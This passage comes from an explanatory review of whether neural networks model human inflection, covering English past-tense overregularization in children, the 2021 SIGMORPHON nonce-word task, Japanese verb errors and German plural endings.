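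The early-stopped networks and the balanced transformer suggest that accuracy on real verbs is a poor guide to how well a network predicts people's answers. Wiemerslage and colleagues tested this relationship across their five networks and seven kinds of inflection, two in English and five in German. The correlation between a network's accuracy on a kind of inflection and its match to people's ratings was −0.17 across the 35 combinations.

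This result is mainly evidence against a strong positive relationship between how well a network inflects verbs and how humanlike it is. It does not show that better inflection makes a network less humanlike. If the 35 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.48 to 0.17, which includes zero, but they are not independent because each network contributes seven of them.

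It also combines two questions. The first is whether more accurate networks match people better on the same kind of inflection. For English, this correlation was 0.44 for regular forms and −0.31 for irregular ones, but neither figure is reliable because there were only five networks. For German, it was positive for most plural endings. The second is whether a given network matches people better on the inflections it gets right more often. This correlation was negative for all five networks, from −0.33 to −0.57, but it was also based on few values.

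A model can be accurate without behaving like people, because accuracy depends only on the model's most probable form. A network that gave every regular past tense a probability of 0.99 would be highly accurate on real verbs, but it could not reproduce people's preference for some regular forms over others.

### The 2021 competition

In 2021, SIGMORPHON, a research group that studies computational models of word structure and sound, held a competition to predict people's judgments of invented words. According to UniMorph's *Shared Task on Morphological Reinflection 2021* (2021), the organizers, led by the psychologist Ben Ambridge, planned to group real words and their inflected forms by sound and then sample invented words from each group.

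Entrants received training data, along with one set of invented words with human ratings and another set without them. According to Calderone, Hathout and Bonami (2021), in *Not quite there yet*, the organizers then used each entry's scores to predict the missing ratings in a statistical regression. They judged the predictions by the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of quantities the regression estimates and L is the probability it gives to the observed ratings. Lower values are better. The competition covered past tenses in English and Dutch and past participles in German.

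| Entry | English | German | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Li's rule learner | −62.2 | −135.0 | −76.5 |
| Network that predicts the pattern | −43.0 | −98.8 | −66.0 |
| Count of words that follow the pattern | −40.7 | −72.9 | −36.8 |
| Network that judges whether a form sounds like a past form | −37.5 | −12.9 | −64.9 |
| Network that writes the whole form | −33.4 | −16.1 | −60.0 |

Wilson and Li entered a simplified version of Albright and Hayes's program, without the part that learns sound rules. It scored best of all the entries in English and German, and had the best total across the three languages. The other four rows are entries by Calderone and colleagues, whose pattern-predicting network came second overall.

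In English, the rule learner's AIC was 19.2 lower than that network's. Both models' scores went into the same kind of regression, so k is the same and the difference comes entirely from L. The observed ratings were therefore e^(19.2/2), or about 15,000, times more probable with the rule learner's scores. This is strong evidence that the rule learner's predictions were better on these words, but the AIC difference does not measure how close either model came to people's ratings.

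Wilson and Li's winning English entry also added a penalty that was not in the original theory. To allow for people's suspected dislike of forms such as *vinded*, it lowered the scores of regular forms whose stems end in *t* or *d*. Wilson and Li set the size of the penalty using the invented words that came with ratings. The penalty could have made predictions worse on the test words, which the organizers had created by a different method. Its apparent success suggests that people judge the sound of the finished word as well as the rule that formed it.

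Calderone and colleagues entered two networks of similar design in the competition. One predicted only the pattern of the inflected form, such as "stem plus /t/", and did not have to reproduce the stem. It did much better than the other, which wrote out the whole form and came second to last. Calderone and colleagues suggested that the first network did better because speakers have trouble choosing a pattern but no trouble remembering the stem they have just heard.

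Another explanation is possible. The weaker network's input included the pattern linking the stem to the proposed form. When it scored *splung*, for example, its input already specified the vowel change. Its probability may therefore reflect how easily it could make the change, whereas people were judging whether the change was a good one.

In English, a simple count of how many known words follow each pattern did almost as well as the better network. The count doesn't depend on how an invented verb sounds beyond the pattern itself. The regression apparently included regular and irregular forms together, so the count's score probably reflects how much of the variation in ratings is between common and rare patterns. A model could therefore have a good AIC even if it distinguishes poorly between verbs in the same class.

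Calderone and colleagues also analysed regular and irregular forms separately, testing their better network on Albright and Hayes's 41 core verbs. The table shows linear correlations, including those for Albright and Hayes's exemplar model.

| Model | Rating, regular | Rating, irregular | Production, regular | Production, irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 0.745 | 0.570 | 0.678 | 0.333 |
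| Exemplar model | 0.448 | 0.488 | 0.446 | 0.517 |
| Network that predicts the pattern | 0.583 | 0.595 | 0.611 | 0.560 |

The rule learner is better on regular forms, and the network is better on irregular ones, especially at predicting what people produce. Calderone and colleagues argued that Albright and Hayes should reconsider their preference for rules over analogy, because the network had no built-in phonetic features. However, a separate program had already compared forms across the whole vocabulary and extracted the patterns that the network learned to predict, so the network did not learn from raw word pairs alone.

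The 41 core verbs, like the rest of Albright and Hayes's set, are also poorly suited to testing for a default rule, because they sound so ordinary that a network can inflect them correctly from their resemblance to known words. Corkery and colleagues suggested a harder test with stranger verbs, such as Prasada and Pinker's *out-Gorbachev*. People readily form *out-Gorbacheved*, but a model that depends on close resemblance should have much more difficulty producing it.

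## Errors on real verbs, during training and after it

Real verbs, unlike invented ones, have correct past tenses, so researchers can count a learner's errors, sort them by kind and follow them over time. A network that learns as children do should resemble them in how many errors it makes, what kinds it makes and when it makes them. This comparison depends on the figures for children, which vary greatly with how researchers collect and average them.

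### How often children overregularize

Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990), in *Overregularization*, counted the irregular past tenses that 69 children produced in recorded conversation. They defined the error rate as

overregularizations / (overregularizations + correct irregular past tenses).

This leaves out sentences such as "Yesterday I come", in which the child does not mark tense, and irregularizations such as *brang*. It includes blends such as *wented*, which have their own column in the table.

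| Child | Irregular past tenses | Errors like *goed* | Errors like *wented* | Error rate (%) | Rate in worst month (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abe | 2,187 | 416 | 95 | 23 | 50 |
| Adam | 2,823 | 44 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Sarah | 2,057 | 60 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Eve | 326 | 23 | 1 | 7 | 21 |
| 65 others | 4,121 | 144 | 12 | 4 | – |
| All | 11,514 | 687 | 117 | 7 | – |

Abe, son of the psychologist Stan Kuczaj, made nearly two-thirds of the errors, so the median error rate of 2.5% across the 25 children with individual transcripts better represents a typical child than the overall rate of 7%. *Overregularization in language acquisition*, the 1992 monograph that followed, covers 83 children and reports the same median.

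The errors fade slowly. Marcus and colleagues cite a rate of 2.8% in a large sample of first graders' speech and estimate 0.8% for fourth graders. They attribute the low rates to blocking, meaning that a child who knows *went* says *goed* only when they fail to recall *went* in time.

Children overregularize much more often in experiments than in spontaneous speech. When Kuczaj gave children a verb and asked for its past tense, three- and four-year-olds overregularized 29% of the time and five- and six-year-olds 49%. Marcus and colleagues suspected that hearing the stem makes the regular form easier to produce. They tested this on recordings in which one child, Abe, used both the right and the wrong past tense of the same verb. An adult had just said the stem before 10.4% of his overregularizations but only 4.4% of his correct forms.

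Inflection networks always receive the stem, so these experiments are the closer comparison. Compared with the children in them, a network that overregularized a third of its irregular verbs partway through training would look similar.

### Single verbs with high rates

Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, argued that a low average rate of overregularization is weak evidence of how children treat any particular verb. On his account, the regular and irregular forms of a verb compete for a while, and the child gives up the regular form only after hearing the irregular one many times. Common verbs get through this period quickly and then supply most of the data.

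As a hypothetical example, suppose a child's error rate on each verb falls steadily from 50% to zero over the first 200 uses, so that 50 of those uses are wrong. If the child uses one verb 40 times a week and another twice a week, the totals over three years are 6,240 and 312 uses. The error rate is 0.8% for the common verb and 16% for the rare one, but the pooled rate is only 1.5%. Both accounts therefore predict a low overall rate.

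Abe's verbs differ in just this way. The figures below come from Marcus and colleagues' counts.

| Verb | Recorded past tenses | Overregularized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| say | 280 | 1 |
| see | 163 | 3 |
| eat | 102 | 20 |
| come | 73 | 74 |
| 40 verbs with fewer than ten uses each | 152 | 59 |

*Say* alone counts for almost twice as much in Abe's average as the 40 rarer verbs together. If each verb counts once, his median rate is 50%.

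Marcus and colleagues distrusted error rates for rare verbs, because the rate for a verb that appears twice can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Maratsos replied that an average over many such verbs is reliable even if the individual rates are not. A more serious problem is that some errors may date from before Abe had learned the irregular form, when nothing blocked the rule. Maratsos therefore counted only what Abe said after his first correct use of each verb, and the rates for the rarer verbs were lower but still high.

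Common verbs are the best test of blocking because they can be followed month by month. If blocking is right, errors should almost stop once the child knows the irregular form. Of the 15 common verbs that Maratsos describes, only *fall* clearly fit this prediction. Eight, including *eat* and *go*, improved slowly over months. *Win*, *hear* and *come* showed no clear improvement, and Abe hardly ever overregularized *forget*, *find* or *say*. *See* had many errors in its first five months, but so few later that its overall error rate was 3%.

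This is strong evidence against quick blocking in Abe, who was far from typical. The evidence is weaker for Adam and Sarah, because the recordings contain only a few examples of each of their rarer verbs. Maratsos estimated that the recordings captured about a fiftieth of what Adam said, so a short period of frequent errors could easily have gone unrecorded, though this doesn't show that one occurred.

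Maratsos pointed out that two past tenses of a verb could also compete in a system with rules, so competition between forms does not imply a network. His argument removes some of the support for the dual-route account without supporting the network account.

### Rarer kinds of error

Marcus and colleagues counted 117 blends among 804 errors, but Abe produced 95 of the blends, about half of them past tenses of *get*. The other 68 children produced 22 blends in 9,327 irregular past tenses, or about 0.2%. Kuczaj found that children often accepted blends as correct and sometimes used them in conversation, but almost never produced them when an experimenter had just supplied the stem.

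Irregularizations are rarer still. Marcus and colleagues did not count them as overregularizations, because a form like *brang* involves two irregular patterns and no regular one. They found very few in their recordings, so a network that often turned regular verbs into irregular ones would differ from children even if it made few errors overall.

### The U-shaped course in children

Children keep producing correct irregular past tenses during the period when they make errors such as *comed*. Even in Abe's worst month, only half of his irregular past tenses were wrong. Textbooks often describe children as saying *came*, then *comed*, then *came* again, which would make the share of correct forms fall and recover with age in a U shape. Across the vocabulary as a whole, the drop is shallower than this description implies.

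There is better evidence for the first part of the U, a period without errors. It could be an accident, because a child with a low error rate may go a long time before making a first mistake. Marcus and colleagues therefore asked how likely such a run would be if the rate never changed. If the rate is p, the chance that the first n irregular past tenses are all correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Adam produced 424 correct forms before his first error. If his error rate had always been 1.74%, his average for the whole period, the probability of this would be 0.9826⁴²⁴, or about 0.0006. For Sarah, who produced 253 correct forms before her first error, the probability is about 0.0004. For Eve, who produced only eight, it is 0.54, so her data are not evidence that her error rate changed.

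Adam and Sarah did get slightly worse, and they made errors on verbs they had already mastered. Adam had previously used the correct past tense of 15 of the 23 verbs he overregularized. The 1992 monograph links the start of the errors to when children begin to mark the past tense of regular verbs reliably and stop saying "Yesterday I walk".

Individual verbs rarely follow a neat U-shaped curve either. Adam overregularized *feel* at two years and eleven months and again at five years and two months. Overregularization rates for many of Abe's verbs rose and fell with no clear trend, though with only a few uses of each verb a month, much of that variation could be chance.

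### How the 1986 network got worse

Rumelhart and McClelland's network produced a U-shaped learning curve because they changed its training data. Most of the ten verbs it learned first were irregular, but about 80% of the 410 added later were regular. Most adjustments to the shared weights then favoured the regular ending, so the network began to overregularize irregular verbs it had already learned. It recovered within a few passes through the data.

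Rumelhart and McClelland justified the change by assuming that young children know mostly irregular verbs and then learn many regular ones in a short time. Pinker and Prince replied that regular verbs made up about half of the verbs in samples of children's speech throughout the period. That figure does not settle the question, because small samples contain mostly common verbs, and a child who keeps learning verbs must eventually know more regular than irregular ones.

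Marcus and colleagues therefore tested several versions of the idea, counting regular verbs in parents' speech, in children's speech and in children's vocabularies. They found no sign that children made more errors when the number or proportion of regular verbs increased. The network's errors followed a sudden change and soon disappeared, whereas children's errors continue at a low rate for years.

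They also found that children overregularized an irregular verb less often if it sounded like other irregular verbs, but that resembling regular verbs did not make errors more likely. A network in which all verbs share the same weights would be expected to show both effects.

### A constant diet

Kirov and Cotterell kept the training data the same throughout, and found no U-shape for irregular verbs as a whole. For some individual verbs, the network's answers alternated between right and wrong, a pattern that Plunkett and Marchman had called a micro U-shape. The table gives the outputs that Kirov and Cotterell listed for four verbs, with the training pass in brackets. They transcribed the outputs phonetically, and one of them, kət, is probably *caught*.

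| Verb | Outputs in order |
|---|---|
| cling | clinged (5), clung (11), cling (13), clinged (14), clung (18), clinged (21), clung (28, 40) |
| mislead | misleaded (8), misled (19, 21, 23), misleaded (24), misled (29), misleaded (30), misled (41) |
| catch | catch (7, 31), caught (43), catch (44, 51), caught (52), catch (66), caught (73) |
| fly | flied (6), flew (31), flied (40), flay (42), flied (47), flew (56), flied (62), flew (70) |

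After the last pass shown, the network always got these verbs right.

Kirov and Cotterell describe the verbs as moving between correct and overregularized forms. That description fits *mislead* best. In this list, the network left *catch* unchanged and never produced *catched*. It also left *cling* unchanged once, and gave *fly* a new vowel with no ending.

All four verbs start with an error, whereas Adam and Sarah started with long runs of correct forms. This probably isn't limited to these four verbs, since Corkery and colleagues' copies of the network still got most irregular verbs in the training data wrong after ten passes. That is probably because each verb counted once, so nearly all the examples followed the regular pattern. Children hear *went* and *came* far more often than most regular verbs and can memorize them before they know any pattern.

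The alternation itself is weak evidence of childlike learning. Marcus and colleagues had already objected to Plunkett and Marchman's use of the term "U-shaped", because even coin flips contain stretches that go from right to wrong and back. Something similar can happen in an encoder-decoder, whose answer is the form it assigns the highest probability. If *clung* falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and *clinged* rises from 0.48 to 0.50, the answer changes although the network has hardly changed. To distinguish this from real forgetting, researchers would need the probabilities at each training pass as well as the answers.

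Kirov and Cotterell noted that not every irregular verb alternated, and they did not claim that the network learns as a child does. Other networks may behave differently, since some of Sabatelli's got worse and then recovered.

### Errors after training

Kirov and Cotterell made the stronger claim that the trained network's errors were like people's. When it got an irregular verb outside its training data wrong, it always added the regular ending, as in *throwed*. It made no blends like *ated*.

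The resemblance to children's errors is weaker than it seems. A child who says *throwed* has probably heard *threw* many times, but *throw* was not in the network's training data, so it was effectively a wug test. A wrong answer on an irregular verb from the training data would be closer to a child's error. By the end of training, the network got all but about three of those verbs right.

The absence of blends is also less telling than it sounds, since children hardly produce them either when they have just heard the stem.

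The errors on new regular verbs fit the claim less well. Kirov and Cotterell list four such errors and describe each as a change to a single vowel.

| Verb | Network's past tense | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| thin | thun | new vowel and no ending, as in *spin/spun* |
| try | traud | new vowel plus the regular /d/ |
| drawl | drooled | new vowel plus the regular /d/ |
| institutionalize | instititionalized | wrong vowel inside the stem, correct ending |

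*Thun* is an irregularization, a kind of error children rarely make. If the network had only miscopied the vowel, it should still have added the ending and produced *thunned*.

*Traud* and *drooled* are harder to classify. They look like blends, with a changed vowel and a regular ending, but the network may simply have copied the stem badly, as it did with *institutionalize*. That would make them copying errors rather than inflection errors like *ated*. Researchers could check the probabilities the network assigned to other forms. If *traud* is a blend, the network should also have given some probability to an irregular past tense of *try* with the same vowel and no ending.

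The network made these errors on fewer than 1% of the roughly 770 new regular verbs it was tested on. Its published accuracy implies about seven errors, although Kirov and Cotterell call their list of four complete. Either number is too small to compare the mix of errors with children's, but the errors do show that the network did not err only towards the regular pattern.

### Sorting errors in twelve languages

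Gorman, McCarthy and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Inflects but OK*, examined a much larger set of errors. They took the two best systems from a 2017 competition in which networks inflected words in 52 languages, and classified by hand the errors these systems made in twelve of the languages. Both systems were encoder-decoders, trained on up to 10,000 examples per language and tested on 1,000 more.

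The annotators first checked whether the supposedly correct answer was wrong or incomplete. If it was sound, they checked whether the network's answer was "silly", meaning that no pattern in the language could explain it. The remaining errors either used a real pattern on the wrong word, which Gorman and colleagues call an allomorphy error, or broke a spelling convention. When two annotators classified the same errors in Dutch, English and Spanish, they agreed at least 86% of the time.

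The test data contained 306 wrong or incomplete answers, mostly because a program had extracted them incorrectly from the online dictionary Wiktionary. The next table shows the networks' own errors.

| Kind of error | First system | Second system | Share of both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pattern, wrong word | 435 | 502 | 81 |
| Spelling | 55 | 71 | 11 |
| Silly | 59 | 37 | 8 |

Silly errors like the 1986 network's *membled* had become uncommon but still occurred. One system shortened *Schädlingsbekämpfungsmittel*, the German word for "pesticide", to *Schädlingsbekämpfungsmit*. In English, where the test covered only verbs, neither system made a silly error.

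Many of the allomorphy errors were ones that any learner might make, because the word's spelling doesn't show which pattern it follows. Gorman and colleagues concluded that speakers have to memorize such words and that no network can predict their forms. They also noticed that the networks made some of the same errors as children, including overusing two common German plural endings.

Their categories do not separate overregularization from irregularization, though, and their examples include both. For the past tense of German *saufen* ("drink"), both systems gave the regular *saufte* instead of *soff*. For Dutch *printen* ("print"), both gave *pront* instead of the regular *printte*, the same kind of error as *thun*. The study therefore shows that modern networks mostly make errors that are possible in the language. Without separate counts for the two kinds of error, it cannot show whether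 the networks favour the regular pattern as strongly as children do.

### A rare class of Japanese verbs

A count of errors can also fail to show which verbs they occur on. Japanese past tenses usually end in *-ta* or a variant of it. Verbs like *taberu* ("eat") replace *-ru* with *-ta*, giving *tabeta*. A few other verbs ending in *-eru* double the consonant, so *akirekaeru* ("be shocked") becomes *akirekaetta*. Zhang (2026), in *When Irregularity Helps*, treats these as an irregular subtype, which makes up 37 of the study's 3,958 verbs, or 0.9%.

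Zhang trained two transformers, which got 97.98% and 97.73% of past tenses right. According to the paper, the rare subtype caused 15.8% of the first transformer's errors, more than 17 times its share of the data. When Zhang removed these verbs, accuracy rose to 99.98% and 99.75%. Removing all the irregular verbs reportedly helped less, so Zhang suggested that some irregularity may help a network generalize.

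The published numbers are not consistent enough to support that much. The list of errors by type contains only eight for the first transformer, two of them (25%) on the rare subtype. Eight errors would match the reported accuracy if the test set had 396 verbs, a tenth of the data. But then a single error would lower accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, so the 99.98% reported for one run would be impossible.

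Some of the improvement is also automatic, because Zhang removed the subtype from the test as well as from training, which eliminated any errors on those verbs. This accounts for two of the eight errors by which the first transformer improved. The other six would have to come from better answers to the remaining verbs, and training again with several random seeds would show whether that improvement is reliable.

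The errors could still plausibly be concentrated in this subtype, because a test set of that size would contain only about four such verbs, and the first transformer got two wrong. Spelling does little to distinguish these verbs from others, since *taberu* and *akirekaeru* both end in *-eru*.

The transformers also made errors in both directions. They left out the doubled consonant where it belonged, which resembles overregularization, and added it to regular verbs, turning *dekita* ("was able") into *dekitta*. The first transformer made three errors on verbs of the *taberu* class, mostly by adding the consonant, so it overextended the rarer pattern about as often as it missed it. Zhang excluded *suru* ("do") and *kuru* ("come"), the standard irregular verbs of Japanese, so these errors come from confusing two similar patterns and provide little evidence of how well the transformers remember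 isolated exceptions like *went*.

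## German plurals, where no ending has a majority

The English past tense can't show whether a network has learned a default or only the most frequent pattern, because the regular ending is both. German plurals separate the two, because none of the five endings covers half of the nouns, and the one that some linguists regard as the default is among the rarest.

### Five endings

Beser (2021), in *Falling Through the Gaps*, gives these counts for nouns in the German part of CELEX.

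| Ending | Example | Noun types | Share of types (%) | Share of tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -(e)n | Straße, Straßen ("street") | 12,365 | 48 | 45 |
| -e | Hund, Hunde ("dog") | 6,836 | 27 | 21 |
| none | Daumen, Daumen ("thumb") | 4,320 | 17 | 29 |
| -er | Wald, Wälder ("forest") | 1,067 | 4 | 3 |
| -s | Auto, Autos ("car") | 1,061 | 4 | 2 |

Some plurals also change the vowel of the stem, as *Wälder* does. Most studies ignore this change, called umlaut, and compare only the endings.

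The share of German nouns that take -s depends on which nouns one counts. In *Where Defaults Don't Help*, Nakisa and Hahn found -s on 3.9% of their CELEX nouns, but on 6.6% after they removed most compounds. The last part of a German compound determines its plural, so a list with many compounds counts the same plural repeatedly.

A noun's gender is a strong clue to its plural ending. Every German noun is masculine, feminine or neuter, and the article before it (*der*, *die* or *das*) usually shows which. Most feminine nouns take -(e)n, while masculine and neuter nouns often take -e or no ending. For example, the feminine noun *Wahl* ("vote") rhymes with the neuter noun *Mal* ("time"), but their plurals are *Wahlen* and *Male*.

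A noun's sound also affects its plural ending. Nouns that end in a weak vowel, like *Straße*, generally take -(e)n, and those that end in a full vowel, like *Auto*, generally take -s. But these are only tendencies, and even nouns that rhyme can take different endings. *Kind* ("child") and *Rind* ("cow") become *Kinder* and *Rinder*, whereas *Wind* becomes *Winde*. A 1977 description of the system needed ten rules and 19 lists of exceptions.

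### The argument that -s is the default

Marcus, Brinkmann and colleagues argued in *German inflection* (1995) that speakers use a mental rule to form plurals with the rare ending -s, but form other plurals from memory or by analogy. Their shorter conference paper, *German Inflection* (1993), had already listed the circumstances in which German speakers use -s.

| Circumstance | Plural in -s | Ordinary noun for comparison |
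|---|---|---|
| Surname | die Manns | Mann, Männer ("man") |
| Product name | Kadetts (a car model) | Kadett, Kadetten ("cadet") |
| Recent borrowing | Cafés, Kiosks | |
| Shortened word | Wessis, from *Westdeutsche* ("West Germans") | |
| Acronym | GmbHs (limited companies) | |
| Word that imitates a sound | Wauwaus ("dogs") | |
| Conjunction used as a noun | Wenns und Abers ("ifs and buts") | |

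English speakers use the regular plural in the same circumstances, as in *Maple Leafs*. According to Marcus and colleagues, memory cannot supply a plural for any of these words, because they are either unfamiliar or not ordinary nouns. The words have no sound pattern in common, and -s also appears on words that rhyme with nouns of other classes, such as *Labels* beside *Kabel* ("cables").

The argument against networks is that they extend an ending to a new word only if the ending is frequent or the word resembles others that take it. German -s is rare, and the words that take it are too varied for an unfamiliar noun to resemble them. A network therefore has no basis for putting -s on an odd-sounding noun, so if speakers do, they must have some other mechanism.

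The second step is the weakest, because many nouns that take -s share features a network could learn, such as a full vowel at the end. The third step depends on how speakers pluralize odd-sounding nouns.

### Rating *Bral* and *Plaupf*

Marcus and colleagues invented 24 one-syllable nouns. Twelve were Rhymes, such as *Bral* and *Spert*, which rhyme with existing German nouns. The other twelve were Non-Rhymes, such as *Plaupf* and *Fnöhk*, whose sound sequences are possible in German but rare. The nouns appeared in sentences as ordinary words, names or foreign words, and people rated the possible plurals.

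If -s is the default, people should like it better on ordinary Non-Rhymes than on ordinary Rhymes, because Non-Rhymes don't bring to mind similar nouns that suggest another ending. They should like the other endings better on Rhymes. For names, people should like -s regardless of how the noun sounds. Marcus and colleagues expected a single network to favour the common endings throughout.

*Inflecting when there's no majority* (McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez, 2020) summarizes the results of the 1995 experiment, which had 48 participants. The ending -s had the highest rating for 2 of the 12 Rhymes and 7 of the 12 Non-Rhymes. Across all the nouns, -e had the highest average rating, but -s was the only ending that people rated higher on Non-Rhymes than on Rhymes.

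That difference amounts to five nouns. If the two kinds of noun did not really differ, nine successes among 24 nouns would still split at least this unevenly about 9% of the time. This calculation treats each noun as a single observation, ignoring the individual ratings, but it shows how much the result depends on which nouns were chosen.

The sentences may also have raised the ratings of -s, because some used the nouns as surnames, which must take -s in German. Ulrike Hahn and Ramin Nakisa later reanalysed the ratings and found that -s scored much higher for surnames than for other names. McCurdy and colleagues suggest that the surnames made participants more willing to accept -s in general. This could explain why the ratings of -s were high, but not why they were higher for Non-Rhymes, since Rhymes and Non-Rhymes both appeared as names.

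### Evidence from other speakers

Eugen Zaretsky and Benjamin Lange gave the same 24 nouns to 585 German speakers, who saw each noun with an article but without a sentence around it and wrote down its plural. The participants used -s much less than the 1995 ratings would suggest. Zaretsky and Lange concluded that -(e)n, -e and -s are all productive. Zaretsky (2021) went further and concluded that single-route models explain the distribution of endings better than dual-route models do.

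Marcus and colleagues had already objected to this kind of test. In the 1980s, the linguist Klaus-Michael Köpcke asked people for the plurals of 50 isolated nonce nouns. Marcus and colleagues argued that the participants presumably treated these as ordinary German nouns, which invites analogy, and that a default would appear only where analogy is impossible, as with names. This is a reasonable explanation for the low overall use of -s. But they also predicted that, among ordinary nouns, -s would be better on Non-Rhymes than on Rhymes, and a test with isolated nouns can check that.

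Reaction times provide some independent support for their view. In *Processing and representation of German -n plurals*, Sonnenstuhl and Huth had people decide whether strings of letters were real words. The frequency of a plural form affected response times for plurals in -(e)n and -er, but not for plurals in -s. One would expect this if speakers build -s plurals by rule and store the others whole.

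The other endings can behave like defaults too. *Some problems with the lexical status of nondefault inflection*, a 1999 commentary by Peter Indefrey, argues that speakers extend -n and -e further than analogy alone would allow. McCurdy and colleagues explain that speakers use these endings where the sound of a word rules out -s. For example, the plural of the letter *X* is *Xe*, and the acronym *MAZ* ("magnetic recording") becomes *MAZen*. If use with letters and acronyms is evidence of a rule, then German has rules for -e and -n as well as -s.

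Köpcke's alternative has no default. He proposes that speakers learn schemas, which are typical shapes of singular and plural nouns that indicate number more or less reliably. In *Processing of German plural nouns*, Köpcke, Schimke and Wecker (2021) tested how people recognize nonce nouns with and without the article *die*. They argue that schemas can explain the results in both conditions, although the results differed.

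### Adding a default rule to a model

Nakisa and Hahn asked in 1996 whether a default rule would help a model inflect real nouns. They built three models that take the sounds of a singular noun and assign the noun to one of 15 plural classes. The first uses the class of the most similar known noun. The second is the generalized context model, the exemplar model described earlier, and the third is a neural network.

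Nakisa and Hahn then made a hybrid version of each model, following the dual-route account. They removed all 282 nouns in -s from the training data and added a rule that supplies -s when memory fails. In the first model, memory fails if even the most similar noun is too different from the new one. In the other two, it fails if the best answer is too weak. They tried every possible threshold for failure and kept the best one. The table shows the percentage of 4,325 new nouns that each model classified correctly.

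| Model | Without a default rule | With a default rule |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar noun | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| Exemplar model | 75.0 | 74.6 |
| Network | 83.5 | 82.4 |

The paper also gives the last figure as 81.4%, but either way the rule did not help. A threshold that caught more of the nouns that take -s also put -s on nouns that needed another ending.

Nakisa and Hahn constructed two artificial languages to find out when a default rule would be useful. The rule helped when the irregular nouns formed tight clusters and the regular ones were spread evenly across all possible sounds. Regular nouns just outside a cluster then benefit most, because a model without the rule would assign them to the cluster. German nouns that take -s are not spread in this way.

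The test favored the hybrids because Nakisa and Hahn chose the thresholds on the same nouns they used for scoring. However, the differences are small (about 17 nouns for the exemplar model), and the data did not include names, acronyms and quotations, which provide the main evidence for a default. The result shows that a default -s does not help a learner with common nouns, but speakers could still have one for other purposes.

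Hahn and Nakisa tested the invented nouns in 2000. According to McCurdy and colleagues, an exemplar model without a rule matched people's plurals better overall than a version with a rule for -s. But Hahn and Nakisa did not compare Rhymes with Non-Rhymes, the contrast that matters most for testing whether -s is the default. Rainer Goebel and Peter Indefrey made that comparison with an early recurrent network. The network produced -s more often for Non-Rhymes than for Rhymes, as speakers should if -s is the default, but too rarely for Goebel and Indefrey to count this as default behaviour.

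### 150 speakers and 25 networks

McCurdy and colleagues made the task as similar as they could for people and modern networks. They recruited 150 native speakers online and presented all 24 nouns as neuter, as in *das Bral*. Köpcke's results suggested that speakers don't strongly favour any one plural for neuter nouns of one syllable, so these nouns might be especially hard for a network. Participants first wrote a plural for every noun, then rated eight possible plurals of each from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

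The networks had the same design as Kirov and Cotterell's encoder-decoder. Each took as input a symbol for the noun's gender, then the letters of the singular, and produced the plural. McCurdy and colleagues trained 25 copies with different random seeds on 8,694 nouns. On average, they got 88.8% of 1,320 new nouns right.

To compare accuracy across endings, McCurdy and colleagues used a score called F1. It combines precision (P), the share of a model's -s plurals that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the true -s plurals that the model finds:

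F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For -s, precision was 0.64 and recall 0.56, which gives an F1 of 0.60. The networks reached 0.84 for -er, which is about as rare, so rarity alone cannot explain their difficulty with -s.

The next table shows the percentage of answers with each ending for the invented nouns.

| Ending | Speakers, Rhymes | Speakers, Non-Rhymes | Networks, Rhymes | Networks, Non-Rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
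| -e | 45.3 | 44.7 | 68.3 | 91.7 |
| -(e)n | 25.0 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| -er | 17.4 | 6.7 | 21.7 | 2.7 |
| -s | 4.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| none | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| other | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |

Speakers and networks both used -er much less on Non-Rhymes. Speakers mostly replaced it with -(e)n, and their use of -e hardly changed. The networks replaced it with -e, which made up more than 90% of their answers.

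The training data explain why -e did so well. McCurdy and colleagues counted the endings in the full list of 11,243 nouns and in three groups that resemble the test nouns. The table gives the percentages.

| Ending | All nouns | Neuter nouns | One-syllable nouns | Nouns that rhyme with test nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -(e)n | 37.3 | 3.2 | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| -e | 34.4 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 72.6 |
| none | 19.2 | 21.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
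| -er | 2.9 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| -s | 4.0 | 7.7 | 12.5 | 3.1 |

The ending -e is not the most common one overall, but it is the most common in each of the three groups. The networks had therefore learned which ending suits short neuter nouns, not just the overall frequencies. Their 68% for Rhymes is close to the 73% among real nouns that rhyme with the test nouns. Speakers agreed that -e was the best single answer, but they also used -(e)n for about 30% of the nouns, even though only 3% of real neuter nouns take it.

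### Trouble for both accounts

These results are a problem for the claim that -s is the only default. Speakers used -s for just 6.4% of Non-Rhymes, the words that should need it most. As Marcus and colleagues predicted, -s was more common on Non-Rhymes than on Rhymes, and its relative increase of about 50% was larger than that of -(e)n. But -(e)n also became more common, gaining 174 answers, compared with 41 for -s, out of 1,800 for each kind of noun.

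The ending -s did not stand out in the ratings either. Its average rose from 2.39 on Rhymes to 2.52 on Non-Rhymes, but the average for leaving the noun unchanged rose about as much, from 2.24 to 2.38. The ending -(e)n was rated highest for both kinds of noun, with averages of 3.73 on Rhymes and 3.84 on Non-Rhymes. In a third of cases, people rated a plural they had not produced above the one they had.

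The networks did no better, and their answers had no statistically significant correlation with speakers' answers for any ending. Marcus and colleagues had predicted that a network would extend the most frequent pattern to unfamiliar words, and these networks did so with -e. The reversed pattern for -s is weak evidence because each network gave one answer per noun, so the 3.7% and 2.3% in the table are only about 11 and 7 answers out of 300. The rise of -e from 205 answers to 275 is much stronger evidence.

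As with English verbs, some of the difference probably comes from training on one correct form per word. German speakers may hear more than one plural for the same noun, since northerners say *Mädels* ("girls") where some southerners say *Mädeln*. McCurdy and colleagues suggest adding such variation to the training data, which might make the networks' answers more varied but would not necessarily lead them to use -(e)n more for Non-Rhymes.

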